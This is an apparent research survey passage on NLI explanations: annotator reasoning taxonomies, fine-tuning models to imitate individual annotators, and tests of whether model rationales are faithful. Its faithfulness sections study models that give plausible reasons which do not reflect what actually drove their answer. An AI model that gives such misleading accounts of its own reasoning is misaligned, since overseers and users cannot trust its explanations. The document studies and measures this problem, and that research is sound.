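e-SNLI's labels are fixed, so other data is needed to study how the kinds of reasoning relate to disagreement about labels. In *Agree, Disagree, Explain*, Hong and colleagues applied the taxonomy to 1,404 explanations from LiveNLI and all 1,933 from VariErr. One annotator sorted the explanations, and a second sorted 100 from each dataset as a check. Agreement was slightly lower than on e-SNLI, with a kappa of 0.828 for LiveNLI and 0.792 for VariErr.

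One example of the main finding has a premise about a woman preparing dinner and the hypothesis that she is making dessert. One person chooses neutral because the premise doesn't mention dessert but doesn't rule it out. Another chooses contradiction because the premise doesn't mention dessert, and dessert is a different type of food from dinner. Both explanations are categorized as Absence of Mention, but the two people drew different conclusions from the same missing information.

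To measure how common this is, Hong and colleagues compared items by how four annotators' labels split. For each pair of explanations, they recorded whether the kinds of reasoning matched and how similar the texts were.

| Split of the four labels | VariErr, same kind | VariErr, cosine | LiveNLI, same kind | LiveNLI, cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All the same | 76% | 0.529 | 62% | 0.581 |
| Three and one | 60% | 0.528 | 56% | 0.545 |
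| Two and two | 56% | 0.492 | 60% | 0.553 |
| Two, one and one | 50% | 0.482 | 54% | 0.536 |

Even when the annotators used all three labels, at least half of the pairs of explanations shared a kind of reasoning. Cosine similarity was only about 0.05 lower than on unanimous items. Explanations of the same item share much of their subject matter, which keeps the similarity high, but the results still fit the dinner example, since annotators who disagree over the label often don't give clearly different kinds of reasons.

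Researchers who score rationales by similarity on ambiguous items should therefore compare each one with explanations of its own label first.

Hong and colleagues also tentatively suggest that kinds of reasoning reflect the similarity of explanations better than labels do. In LiveNLI, ranking the four groups by shared kinds gives the same order as ranking them by cosine similarity, while ranking them by label agreement swaps the middle two. But those two groups contain only about 40 and 27 items, and their cosine similarities differ by less than 0.01. In VariErr, shared kinds and label agreement both give the same order as cosine similarity. This is too little evidence to prefer kinds over labels.

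Pairs of annotators who gave the same kind of reason tended to agree on the label, but pairs who agreed on the label agreed less about the kind of reason. Hong and colleagues conclude that reasoning is the main source of variation. However, part of this difference comes from the taxonomy. Absence of Mention usually goes with the neutral label, so two annotators who both give that kind of reason will probably choose the same label. Annotators also have more ways to differ over eight kinds with blurred boundaries than over three labels.

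A difference in kind can exaggerate a difference in reasoning, as an item about a telephone number shows. The premise gives a man's number, which begins with 202, and the hypothesis gives one that begins with 555. All eight annotators whom Hong and colleagues followed chose contradiction. One LiveNLI annotator wrote that the two numbers do not match, which counts as Logic Conflict. Another gave the same reason in different words, writing that the man can be reached at a different number, which counts as Semantic.

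Explanations of the same kind can also make different points. On the item about an author's hunches, one annotator relied on the author's knowledge of the subject and another on the evidence the author offered. Both explanations count as Inferential Knowledge, so the taxonomy doesn't distinguish them. A rationale can therefore match the kind of a human explanation but make a different point, and a set of rationales that includes all eight kinds may still leave out some of the reasons people gave.

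The mixture of kinds also depends on who wrote the explanations. Inferential Knowledge is the most common kind in both e-SNLI and LiveNLI, but Absence of Mention is the most common in VariErr. GPT-4o's long lists of things the premise doesn't mention would therefore seem more human when compared with VariErr's explanations than with e-SNLI's. VariErr's four annotators also differ from one another, even on the same items. Absence of Mention makes up 44% of one annotator's explanations and 28% of another's, while Inferential Knowledge makes up 14% and 30%. A model that matched the annotators' average mixture might not reason much like any of them.

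## Training models on individual annotators' explanations

Some researchers fine-tune models to imitate one annotator at a time, instead of describing kinds of reasoning in a prompt. The first models trained on human explanations could not have learned how people differ, because their training data had only one explanation per item.

### One typical explanation

A model trained on e-SNLI learns what a typical explanation of a photo caption looks like, but it may learn little else. Camburu and colleagues ran their first network on MNLI items without further training, and it labelled 57% of them correctly. When they read the rationales for 100 items, only about 2% of the rationales given with a correct label were correct. Most were off topic or made no sense.

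Zhao and Vydiswaran (2020) objected in *LIREx* that such models ignore the different reasons people have for the same label. In their example, the premise is that a man stands on his motorbike, and the hypothesis is that a man is sitting in a car. One explanation for labeling this a contradiction is that nobody can stand and sit at the same time, and another is that a motorbike isn't a car.

Their system works in four steps:

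1. For each of the three labels, a model highlights the relevant words in the hypothesis, such as "sitting" or "car".
2. A second model, GPT-2, writes a rationale based on the highlighted words, without seeing the label.
3. A selector picks the rationale most likely to go with the correct label.
4. A final model reads the two sentences and the chosen rationale, then gives a label.

Zhao and Vydiswaran hid the label in the second step because a model given the label tends to generate an explanation supporting it, whether or not the label is correct. If a man is playing the drums and the requested label is contradiction, the model may generate an explanation that he isn't playing a musical instrument.

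The system raised accuracy on SNLI from 91.55% to 91.87%, or about 31 more correct answers on the 9,824 test pairs, and made almost no difference on MNLI. Two people checked 100 of the SNLI rationales and found that 97 included the information in the highlighted words. So the rationales do change with the highlights, but this check didn't test whether they were right. The rationales vary because different words are highlighted, so their variety may not resemble the variety among people.

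### Do explanations improve labels?

A gain this small raises the question of whether human explanations help a model label items at all. In *Are Human Explanations Always Helpful?*, Yao, Sen and colleagues (2023) trained two small models, T5 and BART, with and without e-SNLI's explanations in the input. The table gives their label accuracy.

| When the model saw explanations | T5 | BART |
|---|---|---|
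| Never | 0.907 | 0.888 |
| Only when tested | 0.676 | 0.658 |
| In training and when tested | 0.981 | 0.978 |

Models trained without explanations did much worse when given them. Accuracy fell most on neutral items, by more than 40 percentage points. Yao and colleagues suspect that the models misread the negations common in explanations for neutral labels, such as "X does not mean Y".

Models trained with explanations made almost no errors, but the test items also came with explanations, which people had written for the correct label and which often reveal it. Camburu and colleagues trained a network to predict the label from the explanation alone, and it was right 96.83% of the time. The high scores therefore mostly show that a model can learn to infer the label from an explanation, which doesn't help with new items that nobody has explained.

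Training a model on explanations can also improve its labels for reasons unrelated to the explanations' content. In *Regularization Through Reasoning*, Shah, Cogill and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a seven-billion-parameter model to rate conversations for qualities such as naturalness. Adding explanations written by other models improved the results on all 18 combinations of dataset and quality. But some kinds of random word sequences that shared vocabulary with the explanations also helped. The task is quite different from NLI, but the result suggests that better labels do not necessarily show that a model has learned to reason from the explanations.

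### How recognisable annotators are

Training a model on one annotator makes sense only if annotators have lasting habits of their own. *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* tests this with classifiers that predict which of VariErr's four annotators wrote an explanation. The researchers trained the classifiers on 250 items and tested them on the other 250. Random guessing would be correct 25% of the time.

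The first classifier used an embedding of the premise, hypothesis, label and explanation together, and was right 42% of the time. Such embeddings mostly reflect what the sentences are about, which is the same for all four annotators. To reduce this influence, the researchers made one embedding *s* of the premise and hypothesis and another *e* of the label and explanation, both with a length of 1. They then subtracted the part of *e* that points in the same direction as *s*:

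e − (e · s) s

After rescaling the result to a length of 1, they trained another classifier on it, which was right about 57% of the time. This is well above chance, but still wrong for more than two in five explanations. Accuracy rose sharply when the researchers averaged the embeddings of several explanations by the same annotator:

| Explanations averaged | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1 | 57.3% |
| 5 | 78.8% |
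| 10 | 85.3% |
| 20 | 92.3% |
| 50 | 96.4% |

Averaging the embeddings works because the explanations have different subjects but the same author. The variation due to subject partly cancels out, while the effect of the author's habits remains. If the subjects were unrelated, averaging 50 explanations would reduce their influence by a factor of about seven, the square root of 50.

Some of these habits are easy to see in the annotators' wording. One annotator often writes "It is not clear whether", another prefers "We do not know", and a third writes fragments such as "No info about the murder" or just "Irrelevant". The first three phrases can all mean that the premise leaves something out, so a classifier could recognise an annotator's wording even if all four annotators reasoned alike.

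To try to rule out the simplest version of this, the researchers measured 20 features of each explanation, including its length, its punctuation and how often it used words such as "could", and removed everything in the embeddings that a linear model could predict from these features. Group accuracy stayed at 98%. However, favourite phrases may have remained in the embeddings, which also contained the labels, and the annotators used these in different proportions. The results are good evidence that annotators are consistent, but weaker evidence that each has a distinctive way of reasoning.

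### Fine-tuning for each annotator

There are two main ways to train a model on several annotators' explanations. One is to train a single model on all of them, identifying who wrote each one. *Fine-Grained Perspectives* does this with Flan-T5, a small model that generates the rationales, and uses a separate classifier to predict each annotator's labels. The paper reports a label F1 of 92 to 94, compared with 70.5 in an earlier study without explanations, and attributes the gain to the explanations.

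It is hard to see how they could have caused it, because training the explanation writer has no effect on the classifier in one version of the system, and the researchers froze the classifier's weights before training the writer in the other. Other differences between the two studies are a more likely cause.

The rationales resembled the annotators' explanations only moderately, with a ROUGE-L score of about 0.24 in both versions. One example rationale, about economic productivity, ends with "The model probabilities are (0.25, 0.22, 0.55)", which the writer apparently copied from its prompt by mistake.

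The other approach is to give each annotator a separate set of weights. *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* does this mainly with Qwen3-4B, a model with four billion parameters. The researchers left the original weights unchanged and trained a small set of additional weights, called an adapter, for each annotator. Each adapter learned from between 251 and 282 of that person's annotations. For a premise and hypothesis x and the annotator's label and explanation z, training minimises

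−Σ ln π(z | x)

where π(z | x) is the probability that the model gives to writing exactly that label and explanation. This is ordinary supervised fine-tuning, restricted to one person's work.

The researchers also trained a shared adapter on data from all four annotators, with an ID in the prompt to indicate which one to imitate. It predicted labels almost as well as the separate adapters, with an accuracy of 0.632 against 0.638, but it learned little of the annotators' individual habits. A classifier given its rationales in groups of 20 assigned the intended annotator an average probability of only 0.31, compared with 0.85 for the separate adapters.

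### Preferring one valid answer to another

Fine-tuning shows a model what an annotator wrote, but not how that differs from what others wrote about the same item. The researchers' new method, cross-annotator preference optimization (CAPO), adds this comparison by training each adapter further on pairs of answers to the same item. The preferred answer comes from the target annotator and the rejected one from another annotator.

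In the main NLI experiment, both answers have the same label, because otherwise the model could satisfy the training objective by learning which labels the annotator favours.

A VariErr item shows what such a pair might look like. The premise attributes most of a recent acceleration in productivity to information technology, while the hypothesis attributes it to the financial sector. Two annotators gave explanations that support contradiction:

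- Annotator A wrote that the reason for the acceleration is investment in information technology, not in the financial sector.
- Annotator B wrote that investment in information technology explains most of it, not investment in the financial sector.

CAPO trains annotator A's adapter to favor A's answer over B's, and B's adapter to favor B's over A's. The preference therefore reflects who wrote the answer rather than its quality. Because A and B give the same reasons here, the model can learn little from the preference except wording.

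Some of the other pairs contain different reasons, but many probably don't, since Hong and colleagues found that VariErr's annotators usually gave the same kind of reason when they all agreed on the label.

CAPO's loss is a standard one for learning from preferences:

loss = −ln σ(β [r(A) − r(B)])

Here r(A) is the natural logarithm of how many times more likely the model is to write A's answer than it was after fine-tuning, and r(B) is the same for B's answer. The function σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵗ) turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and the researchers set β to 0.1. With invented values for r, training A's adapter on this pair might go as follows:

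- At the start, neither probability has changed, so r(A) and r(B) are both 0. The loss is −ln σ(0) = 0.69.
- Later, A's answer has become about 7 times as likely, so r(A) = 2. B's answer has become about 20 times less likely, so r(B) = −3. The loss is −ln σ(0.1 × 5) = 0.47.

The loss depends only on the difference between r(A) and r(B). If r(A) were −1 and r(B) were −6, the loss would also be 0.47, even though the model had become less likely to write A's answer. CAPO can therefore succeed partly by teaching the model not to write like other annotators.

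Not every answer in the researchers' data can be valid, although they describe the rejected answers as valid alternatives. They used 1,855 annotations across training, development and testing, but VariErr's annotators approved only 1,712 of their own explanations in the second round. At least 143 of the annotations therefore contain an explanation that its author didn't approve. Some of these could be preferred answers, in which case the model learns to imitate a reason that the annotator no longer accepts.

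### Results on VariErr

The researchers compared fine-tuning and CAPO with several prompts, using 100 test items and all four annotators. The best prompt contained 50 of the target annotator's annotations and a profile of the annotator's habits, which the model had written from those examples. The table shows the results for Qwen3-4B.

| Method | Label accuracy | ROUGE-L | Group confidence | Model judge |
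|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt without examples | 0.472 | 0.159 | 0.239 | 0.237 |
| Prompt with profile and 50 examples | 0.545 | 0.201 | 0.494 | 0.282 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.638 | 0.283 | 0.845 | 0.300 |
| CAPO | 0.627 | 0.281 | 0.867 | 0.328 |

The last two columns measure imitation. Group confidence is the average probability that a classifier gives to the intended annotator after seeing 20 of the model's answers together. For the last column, another model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, compared each answer with the four annotators' answers to the same item and picked the most similar. Chance is 0.25 for both measures.

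Fine-tuning accounts for most of the improvement over prompting. CAPO made the model's answers slightly easier to match to the right annotator, but it didn't improve the labels or make the rationales more similar to the annotators' explanations. Out of 400 answers per method, the judge matched 11 more correctly with CAPO, but 4 fewer had the correct label. Even after CAPO, the judge picked the wrong annotator about two times in three, which is unsurprising because a single explanation contains little information about its author.

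Results were similar for Llama-3.2-3B, a slightly smaller model. CAPO raised the judge's accuracy from 0.282 to 0.297 and lowered ROUGE-L from 0.271 to 0.262. Fine-tuning and CAPO each gave a label accuracy of 0.512. About half of VariErr's annotations are neutral, so a model that always answered neutral would do roughly as well.

The researchers also compared the 20 features of style directly, by measuring the KL divergence between their distributions in human and model texts. For Qwen3-4B, the average divergence fell from 0.476 with the best prompt to 0.084 with fine-tuning and 0.081 with CAPO. For Llama-3.2-3B, it was slightly worse with CAPO (0.121) than with fine-tuning (0.113). CAPO brings some features closer to the human texts, such as Qwen3-4B's sentence length, but it doesn't reliably improve the whole set.

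Another measure, the imitation score, shows how a model can overdo an imitation. It compares the average probability that the group classifier assigns to annotator A for three sets of texts: A's own (H), the model's imitations of A (M), and the model's imitations of the other annotators (N).

imitation score = (M − N) / (H − N)

For example, if H is 0.95, M is 0.85 and N is 0.05, the score is 0.80 / 0.90 = 0.89. A score above 1 means the imitation is more recognisable than the person. Llama-3.2-3B reached 1.008 when the researchers let CAPO compare answers with different labels. In the same test, Qwen3-4B's group confidence rose to 0.918 but its label accuracy fell to 0.575. A model can become easier to recognise by exaggerating an annotator's habits, which makes it a less accurate copy.

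### The human check

Two trained raters read rationales for 50 VariErr items. For each item, three systems each wrote one rationale imitating each of the four annotators, so each rater made 600 decisions. The raters considered whether a rationale was coherent, based on the two sentences, compatible with the annotator's own explanation, and similar to that annotator's style and perspective. They then gave a single yes or no answer on whether it made sense.

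| System | Rater 1 | Rater 2 |
|---|---|---|
| CAPO | 45.5% | 46.0% |
| Fine-tuning | 43.5% | 45.5% |
| Prompting | 27.0% | 45.0% |

Both raters ranked CAPO first, fine-tuning second and prompting third, which the researchers take as evidence that CAPO improves the perceived validity of explanations. But CAPO beat fine-tuning by only 4 decisions out of 200 for one rater and 1 for the other, which could easily be chance. The first rater clearly preferred both trained systems to prompting, while the second found almost no difference among the three. The raters agreed on 83% of all decisions, so they applied the instructions similarly except when judging the prompted rationales.

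More than half of the rationales from every system failed, but the raters' single answer doesn't show why. Raters were told to reject a rationale that didn't match the annotator's reasoning style, even if it was a sound reason for its label. A perfect imitation of the annotator who writes "Irrelevant" could pass, although a reader would learn almost nothing from it.

The researchers' examples show that how well a model imitates annotators can differ from how good its explanations are. In one, the premise is "I guess history repeats itself, Jane", and the hypothesis is that the speaker truly thinks the prior situation shows this. The annotator explained that the text doesn't specify what shows that history repeats itself. The fine-tuned model wrote that both sentences suggest history repeats itself, while the CAPO model wrote that the text doesn't mention what the speaker truly thinks.

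The researchers prefer the CAPO rationale because, like the annotator, it points to missing information. This is a reasonable argument for neutral, since "I guess" may not express a firm belief. But the fine-tuned model's rationale is also a reasonable argument for entailment, and its main fault is that it differs from the annotator's explanation.

In another example, CAPO's rationale is clearly better. The premise is "He's a bad lot" and the hypothesis is that he is dishonest. The annotator explained that bad people can be honest or dishonest, and CAPO's rationale was nearly the same. The fine-tuned model's rationale was that he could be dishonest but could also be a good person, which conflicts with the premise.

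Two selected examples can't show which case is more common. In a better test, raters would judge whether each rationale is plausible and supports its label, without seeing the annotator's explanation or knowing whom the model was imitating. They could separately judge how closely the rationale resembles the annotator's explanation. For now, the human check is modest evidence that fine-tuning imitates annotators more closely than prompting does, and very little evidence that CAPO produces better rationales.

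The conclusions are also limited because all four annotators in the training data worked on the same project. The researchers warn that CAPO may behave differently with a larger group. Some annotators' explanations would then be too different from the target annotator's to teach the model fine distinctions. Others would be nearly identical, so training the model to reject them would penalise good imitations. In its present form, the method would also require hundreds of explanations from each new annotator.

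### Larger models without training

Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B are small, so fine-tuning might have worked better partly because they are weak at learning from a prompt. To test this, the researchers gave the prompt with a profile and 50 examples to two much larger models, without fine-tuning them.

| Model and method | Label accuracy | Group confidence | Model judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, CAPO | 0.627 | 0.867 | 0.328 |
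| Llama-3.1-70B, prompted | 0.610 | 0.725 | 0.305 |
| Qwen3-235B, prompted | 0.655 | 0.542 | 0.283 |

Qwen3-235B predicted the annotators' labels better than any of the trained small models, but was much less recognisable as the person it was meant to imitate. Llama-3.1-70B did slightly worse on labels but clearly better on imitation. Predicting labels and imitating a person are therefore partly separate skills, and a larger model doesn't necessarily have both.

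This supports fine-tuning even a small model to get explanations in a particular annotator's style. But the researchers didn't fine-tune the two large models or include them in the human check, so there is no evidence on whether training a capable model on one person's explanations makes its rationales any sounder.

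## Whether a rationale shows how the model chose its label

A rationale can be sound and still not be the reason the model chose its label. Suppose a model has learned that hypotheses containing "nobody" are usually contradictions. Given the premise "A woman is playing a guitar on stage" and the hypothesis "Nobody is making music", it answers "contradiction" because of the word "nobody", but its rationale is that someone who plays a guitar is making music.

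Most readers would accept this rationale, and a person might well have written it. But if the premise were "The concert hall is empty and silent", the hypothesis would follow, and a model that relies on "nobody" would still answer contradiction. The rationale is plausible but not faithful, because it doesn't reflect what led the model to its label.

This can happen even when the model doesn't use a crude shortcut. Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2024) point out in *The Probabilities Also Matter* that one label can have several valid justifications, so a human explanation of the right label may not describe the model's reason. On the item about the man in the Alaska sweatshirt, a model could choose contradiction because Alaska is cold and then write about the two garments. Its rationale would be unfaithful even though it matched one of the human explanations.

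Training on human explanations doesn't directly address this problem. Fine-tuning rewards a model for writing the annotator's label and explanation, however it arrives at the label. The model in the guitar example could keep its shortcut and learn to write better reasons. CAPO, which trains a model to prefer one annotator's answers to another's, has the same limitation. The gap between the reasons a model gives and how it chooses its label could then widen, and readers would find the rationale more convincing. The gap could also narrow, since learning to write about the guitar might teach the model to pay attention to it. Finding out would require measuring faithfulness before and after training, which none of the experiments below does.

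### Inserting a word that changes the label

To test faithfulness, researchers can create a reason and see whether the rationale mentions it. Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues (2023), in *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations*, did this with small models that they had trained on e-SNLI:

1. The model labels an item and writes a rationale.
2. A program inserts one or more words into the item, and the model labels and explains the new version.
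3. If the label changes, the inserted words made a difference, so the new rationale should mention at least one of them. If it doesn't, it counts as unfaithful.

In one item, a man in a black suit plays an instrument in a symphony orchestra, and the hypothesis is "A tall person in a suit." The model chose neutral. When the program changed "a suit" to "a blue suit" in the hypothesis, the model switched to contradiction, which is reasonable because the suit is black. But its rationale was "A man is not a tall person", which doesn't mention the colour.

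The researchers chose the inserted words both at random and with a second model they had trained to find insertions that change the label. Together, these methods changed the label on 61% to 67% of items, depending on the tested model's design, and exposed at least one unfaithful rationale on 31% to 37% of all items.

These figures don't estimate how many rationales are unfaithful, because the program tried several words in several places and counted an item as a failure if any one insertion produced one. More attempts would have raised the total. Passing also proves little, because the test covers only the inserted words. Sun, who applies the test to newer models, notes that the result is uninformative if the label stays the same. An insertion can also make a model attend to some other word, which would then be the more direct reason for the label change. Atanasova and colleagues suspect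 that this is rare but didn't test it.

They also tried a test that starts from the rationale. Many e-SNLI explanations follow templates, and so do the rationales of models trained on them. One rationale for neutral was "Just because people are talking does not mean they are having a chat." The researchers used the two halves as a new premise and hypothesis, "People are talking" and "They are having a chat". The model labelled this pair entailment, so its stated reason for neutral didn't lead it to choose neutral.

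This test found unfaithful rationales on 8% to 10% of all items. But it could build a new pair for only 39% to 45% of items, so roughly 17% to 24% of the rationales it could check failed. The test would be hard to use on rationales modelled on LiveNLI, whose annotators had to avoid such templates. Sia, Belyy and colleagues (2022) propose a related test in *Logical Satisfiability of Counterfactuals for Faithful Explanations in NLI*. A program writes a new hypothesis from the logic of the rationale, then checks whether the model's label for it is consistent with that logic.

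### Tracking changes in probability

A model can pass the insertion test by copying both sentences into every rationale, since the rationale will then always mention the inserted word. The test also registers only changes in the top label, so it can miss an insertion that raises a label's probability from 1% to 49% but count one that raises it from 49% to 51%.

Siegel and colleagues fixed both problems by measuring how much each insertion changes the model's probabilities, using total variation distance. They then correlated this distance with whether the rationale mentions the inserted word. Faithful rationales should mention influential words more often than others, so copying the whole input into the rationale no longer improves the score.

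In one item, three people ride in a carriage pulled by four horses, and the hypothesis is that the horses are scrawny. Inserting "joyous" before "horses" had this effect on Llama 2 70B:

| | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.1% | 75.0% | 23.6% |
| After | 0.1% | 4.9% | 94.4% |

The distance is (0 + 0.701 + 0.708) / 2 = 0.70, so the word was very influential. The new rationale was "The horses are joyous, so they are not scrawny." It seems faithful because it mentions the word, but it isn't plausible because a joyous horse can be thin. This is the reverse of the guitar example.

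Suppose four inserted words move the probabilities by 0.70, 0.60, 0.05 and 0.05. The correlation is 0.99 if the rationales mention only the first two words, and 0.08 if they mention only the first and third.

Siegel and colleagues tested three sizes of Llama 2 on e-SNLI, with 20 human explanations in each prompt. The models wrote their rationales either before or after choosing a label.

| Model and order | Label accuracy | Unfaithful on the insertion test | Correlation |
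|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, label first | 57.7% | 32.5% | 0.245 |
| 7B, rationale first | 47.6% | 43.5% | 0.141 |
| 13B, label first | 67.1% | 39.4% | 0.227 |
| 13B, rationale first | 55.5% | 45.5% | 0.189 |
| 70B, label first | 85.5% | 29.3% | 0.411 |
| 70B, rationale first | 74.9% | 37.2% | 0.304 |

The largest model did best, but even its correlation was only moderate. Writing the rationale before the label made every result worse, although one might expect a reason written first to be closer to the model's real one. Explaining first had not reliably improved GPT-3's label predictions either.

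Both tests check only whether a word appears in the rationale, not how the rationale uses it. In the guitar example, suppose a program had inserted "nobody" and the model had written, "It is false that nobody is making music, because the woman is playing a guitar." This rationale would pass because it contains the word, but it treats "nobody" as part of the hypothesis's meaning, while the model used the word as a cue for contradiction.

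Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, object that such tests measure only whether a model's outputs are consistent with one another, because they ignore its inner workings. Siegel and colleagues reply that if changing a word changes the probabilities, the model does depend on that word, and a rationale can reflect this or fail to. They add that methods that look inside a model can be misleading too. Their reply justifies treating a failed test as evidence that a rationale is unfaithful. But the objection still applies when a model passes, because the reply doesn't show that passing is evidence that the whole rationale is faithful.

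### Results from 2025 and 2026

Newer models do better on these tests. Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025), in *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale on the Faithfulness of LLM Self-Explanations*, tested 75 models on e-SNLI and two common-sense tasks. They found that random insertions rarely change a label, which makes the correlation unfair to long rationales, since these mention many words, most of which had no effect on the label.

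They therefore treated each rationale as a prediction of whether the inserted word had changed the label. They asked for rationales ranging from very concise to very comprehensive and combined the results into a score from 0.5 (no information) to 1 (perfect). Within each family of models, larger ones scored higher, and models that labelled items more accurately also gave more faithful rationales.

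Large models still fail on individual items. In one item, the premise is that an older man sweeps the ground while another person enters a building, and the hypothesis is that the older man is outdoors. Qwen2.5-72B assigned neutral a probability of 99.8%, and its rationale was that he could be sweeping inside. When the researchers changed "the building" to "the greyish building", the model assigned entailment a probability of 93.8%. Its new rationale was that sweeping the ground implies he is outdoors, and it didn't mention the colour.

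Each of these rationales is a reasonable defence of its label, and two annotators could easily have written them. A rater who had human explanations to compare them with would have no reason to reject either one. Only comparing the two versions shows that something other than the stated reasons determined the label.

Siegel and colleagues caution that on ordinary tasks like theirs, an accurate model's real reasons will tend to be plausible anyway. Ambiguous items could be harder, because a model can choose among several acceptable reasons for whichever label it gives. The e-SNLI results can't show whether they are, because each item has one fixed label.

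In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) compared how faithful models' explanations were with how closely they resembled human highlights. They asked ten models to decide whether a premise entailed a hypothesis, then to edit the premise just enough to change their own answer. An edit counted as faithful if the model changed its answer when given the new premise. In the paper's illustration, a model answers that "An animal is running outside" entails that a dog is chasing a ball. It then changes "an animal" to "a cat" and answers no, so the edit is faithful even though the original answer was wrong.

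On e-SNLI, the largest Llama model's edits changed its own answer on about 89% of items, compared with 20% for the smallest. Larger models also more often edited words that people had highlighted. Human-likeness and faithfulness therefore both rose with model size, probably because more capable models are better at both.

Overlap with human highlights and faithfulness did not consistently rise together when the researchers changed the prompt instead of the model. In one condition, the model first listed the words behind its answer and then edited only those. On e-SNLI, this increased the overlap for nine of the ten models, but faithfulness rose for five and fell for five. Average faithfulness barely changed, so Kalyvas and colleagues' description of the prompt as lowering faithfulness is too strong for NLI. The result does show that a prompt can make a model's explanation of its answer look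 more human without making it more accurate.

### NILE and prediction from rationales

One response to these failures is to design a system whose label has to depend on its rationales. Camburu and colleagues had already built a network that wrote a rationale and then chose the label from it. In *NILE*, Kumar and Talukdar (2020) argue that such a rationale can still be an after-the-fact explanation. The network must work out the right label before it can write a reason for it. If explanations of each label have their own typical form, the part of the network that chooses the label can infer it from that form without using the content.

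NILE separates the steps:

1. Three copies of GPT-2, each trained on explanations of one label, write a rationale for entailment, one for neutral and one for contradiction.
2. Another model, RoBERTa, reads the two sentences with these rationales and gives each label a score.
3. The label with the highest score wins, and its rationale becomes the system's explanation.

Kumar and Talukdar checked whether the scores depended on the rationales by replacing each one with a random rationale for the same label from another item. In an early version, label accuracy fell only from 91.6% to 88.1%. RoBERTa had apparently learned to recognise which label a rationale was for, then classified the two sentences without relying on the rationale's content.

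To prevent this, they trained RoBERTa to give mismatched rationales lower scores than the right one. Its accuracy was then 91.3% with real rationales and 35.3% with swapped ones, about what guessing would give. On the SNLI test set, this version labelled 90.7% of items correctly, slightly less than the 91.5% for a system that chose the label directly and attached a rationale afterwards. Human judges found the two systems' rationales about equally correct.

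The drop to 35.3% shows that the final version uses the rationales, but not that its choice of label depends on how good their arguments are. A random rationale is usually about different people and objects, so RoBERTa could reject it for being off topic. A stricter test would replace each rationale with a bad argument about the same premise and hypothesis. RoBERTa also reads the premise and hypothesis themselves, so a word such as "nobody" in them could influence the scores directly.

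Even so, the design suits ambiguous items, since it produces a reason for every label before choosing one. Kumar and Talukdar tested it only on items with a single correct label.

### Reasons within a model's reasoning

Recent reasoning models write a long passage before they answer, often considering several labels. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Threading the Needle*, suggest that this text is a better source of rationales for ambiguous items than a model's defense of a given label. A model can compare the labels while it is still deciding, but may invent a reason if it must argue for one of them, such as contradiction.

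The method first has a reasoning model, DeepSeek R1 or QwQ 32B, work through the item. The same model then lists the sentences in its reasoning that support or oppose each label. Because the model sometimes paraphrases or adds things in these lists, a program replaces each entry with the most similar clause from the original reasoning. On ten VariErr items, this step raised the lists' similarity to one annotator's selection from 0.68 to 0.81.

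To evaluate the extracted reasons, the researchers gave them to three smaller models, which ranked the labels for the 500 VariErr items. The table shows Kendall's tau between these rankings and the human ones when the reasons came from QwQ. Tau is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones.

| Reasons in the prompt | Qwen 7B | Llama 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.497 | 0.407 | 0.480 |
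| Human explanations | 0.741 | 0.439 | 0.499 |
| Rationales written to defend each label | 0.570 | 0.175 | 0.389 |
| Full reasoning | 0.574 | 0.423 | 0.487 |
| Extracted clauses, supporting only | 0.610 | 0.524 | 0.543 |
| Extracted clauses, opposing only | 0.490 | 0.386 | 0.475 |

The supporting clauses did better than rationales written on demand with all three models. They also did better than human explanations with two of the models, even though the human explanations had an advantage because the target rankings were partly based on the labels of the annotators who wrote them. Opposing clauses did slightly worse than no reasons. Chen and colleagues found that reasoning models tend to support a label clearly but reject one in vague terms.

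This method is useful for predicting how people will rank labels, but it doesn't test whether the reasons are faithful in the sense used here. The paper calls an extracted reason faithful if it matches the reasoning text. The smaller models' rankings don't show whether QwQ's own label depended on the extracted reasons. Testing that requires changing the reasoning and observing the answer.

### How far the reasoning determines the answer

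In *Decoupling the Effect of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Chen and colleagues come closer to this by swapping reasoning between models. Each of seven models answered ChaosNLI items after reading either its own reasoning or that of one of the other six, which gave 49 combinations. The researchers then calculated how much of the variation in the results came from the reasoning and how much from the model reading it, and could not attribute a small remainder to either.

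| Result | MNLI, text | MNLI, reader | SNLI, text | SNLI, reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the top label | 99.5% | 0.1% | 98.6% | 0.2% |
| Distance from human votes | 8.7% | 83.3% | 22.2% | 67.7% |
| Ranking of all three labels | 13.1% | 71.1% | 3.3% | 81.7% |

The text almost completely determined how often the top label was right, whichever model read it. The other two results, distance and ranking, depended most on the model's prior leanings. Part of the distance result could come from how the researchers converted the models' scores into probabilities, although a different conversion changed it only slightly. The ranking doesn't depend on the conversion.

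The accuracy result may overstate how much the reasoning drives the label, because the reasoning usually ends by naming an answer, as in "So, A must be the correct choice", which a reader could copy. When the researchers cut the last tenth of the text, the share of the variation in accuracy attributed to the reasoning fell from 99.5% to 65.2% on MNLI and from 98.6% to 43.9% on SNLI. With only the first half, the share was 4.3% on MNLI. Chen and colleagues suspect that the closing statements are responsible but didn't test a version with only those removed.

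Even if the reasons determine the label, they can omit something that influenced it. Siegel and colleagues distinguish between whether a label depends on the text before it and whether that text describes what influenced the label. For example, the word "nobody" might bias a model towards contradiction from the start, and the model might then generate reasons that support that label. The label would depend on those reasons, but they would leave out the word that influenced it.

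For ambiguous items, the probabilities of the other labels also matter. A model may assign 60% to neutral and 35% to entailment, and its reasoning may contain good arguments for both. According to these results, the reasoning explains the choice of neutral much better than it explains the 35%, so it may not be a reliable account of the model's uncertainty.

### Are human explanations faithful?

One objection is that people may also come up with their reasons after choosing a label. Even annotators who explain their own labels may think of a reason only because the form requires one. If so, it seems unfair to fault a model for doing the same, and odd to use human explanations as a standard.

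The objection holds for one use of human explanations, which is testing whether a model reasons as people do. If the explanations don't reliably record how people reach their labels, a close match between them and a model's rationales shows only that people and the model give similar justifications. Training on the explanations might even teach a model to justify its labels the way people do, regardless of how it chose them.

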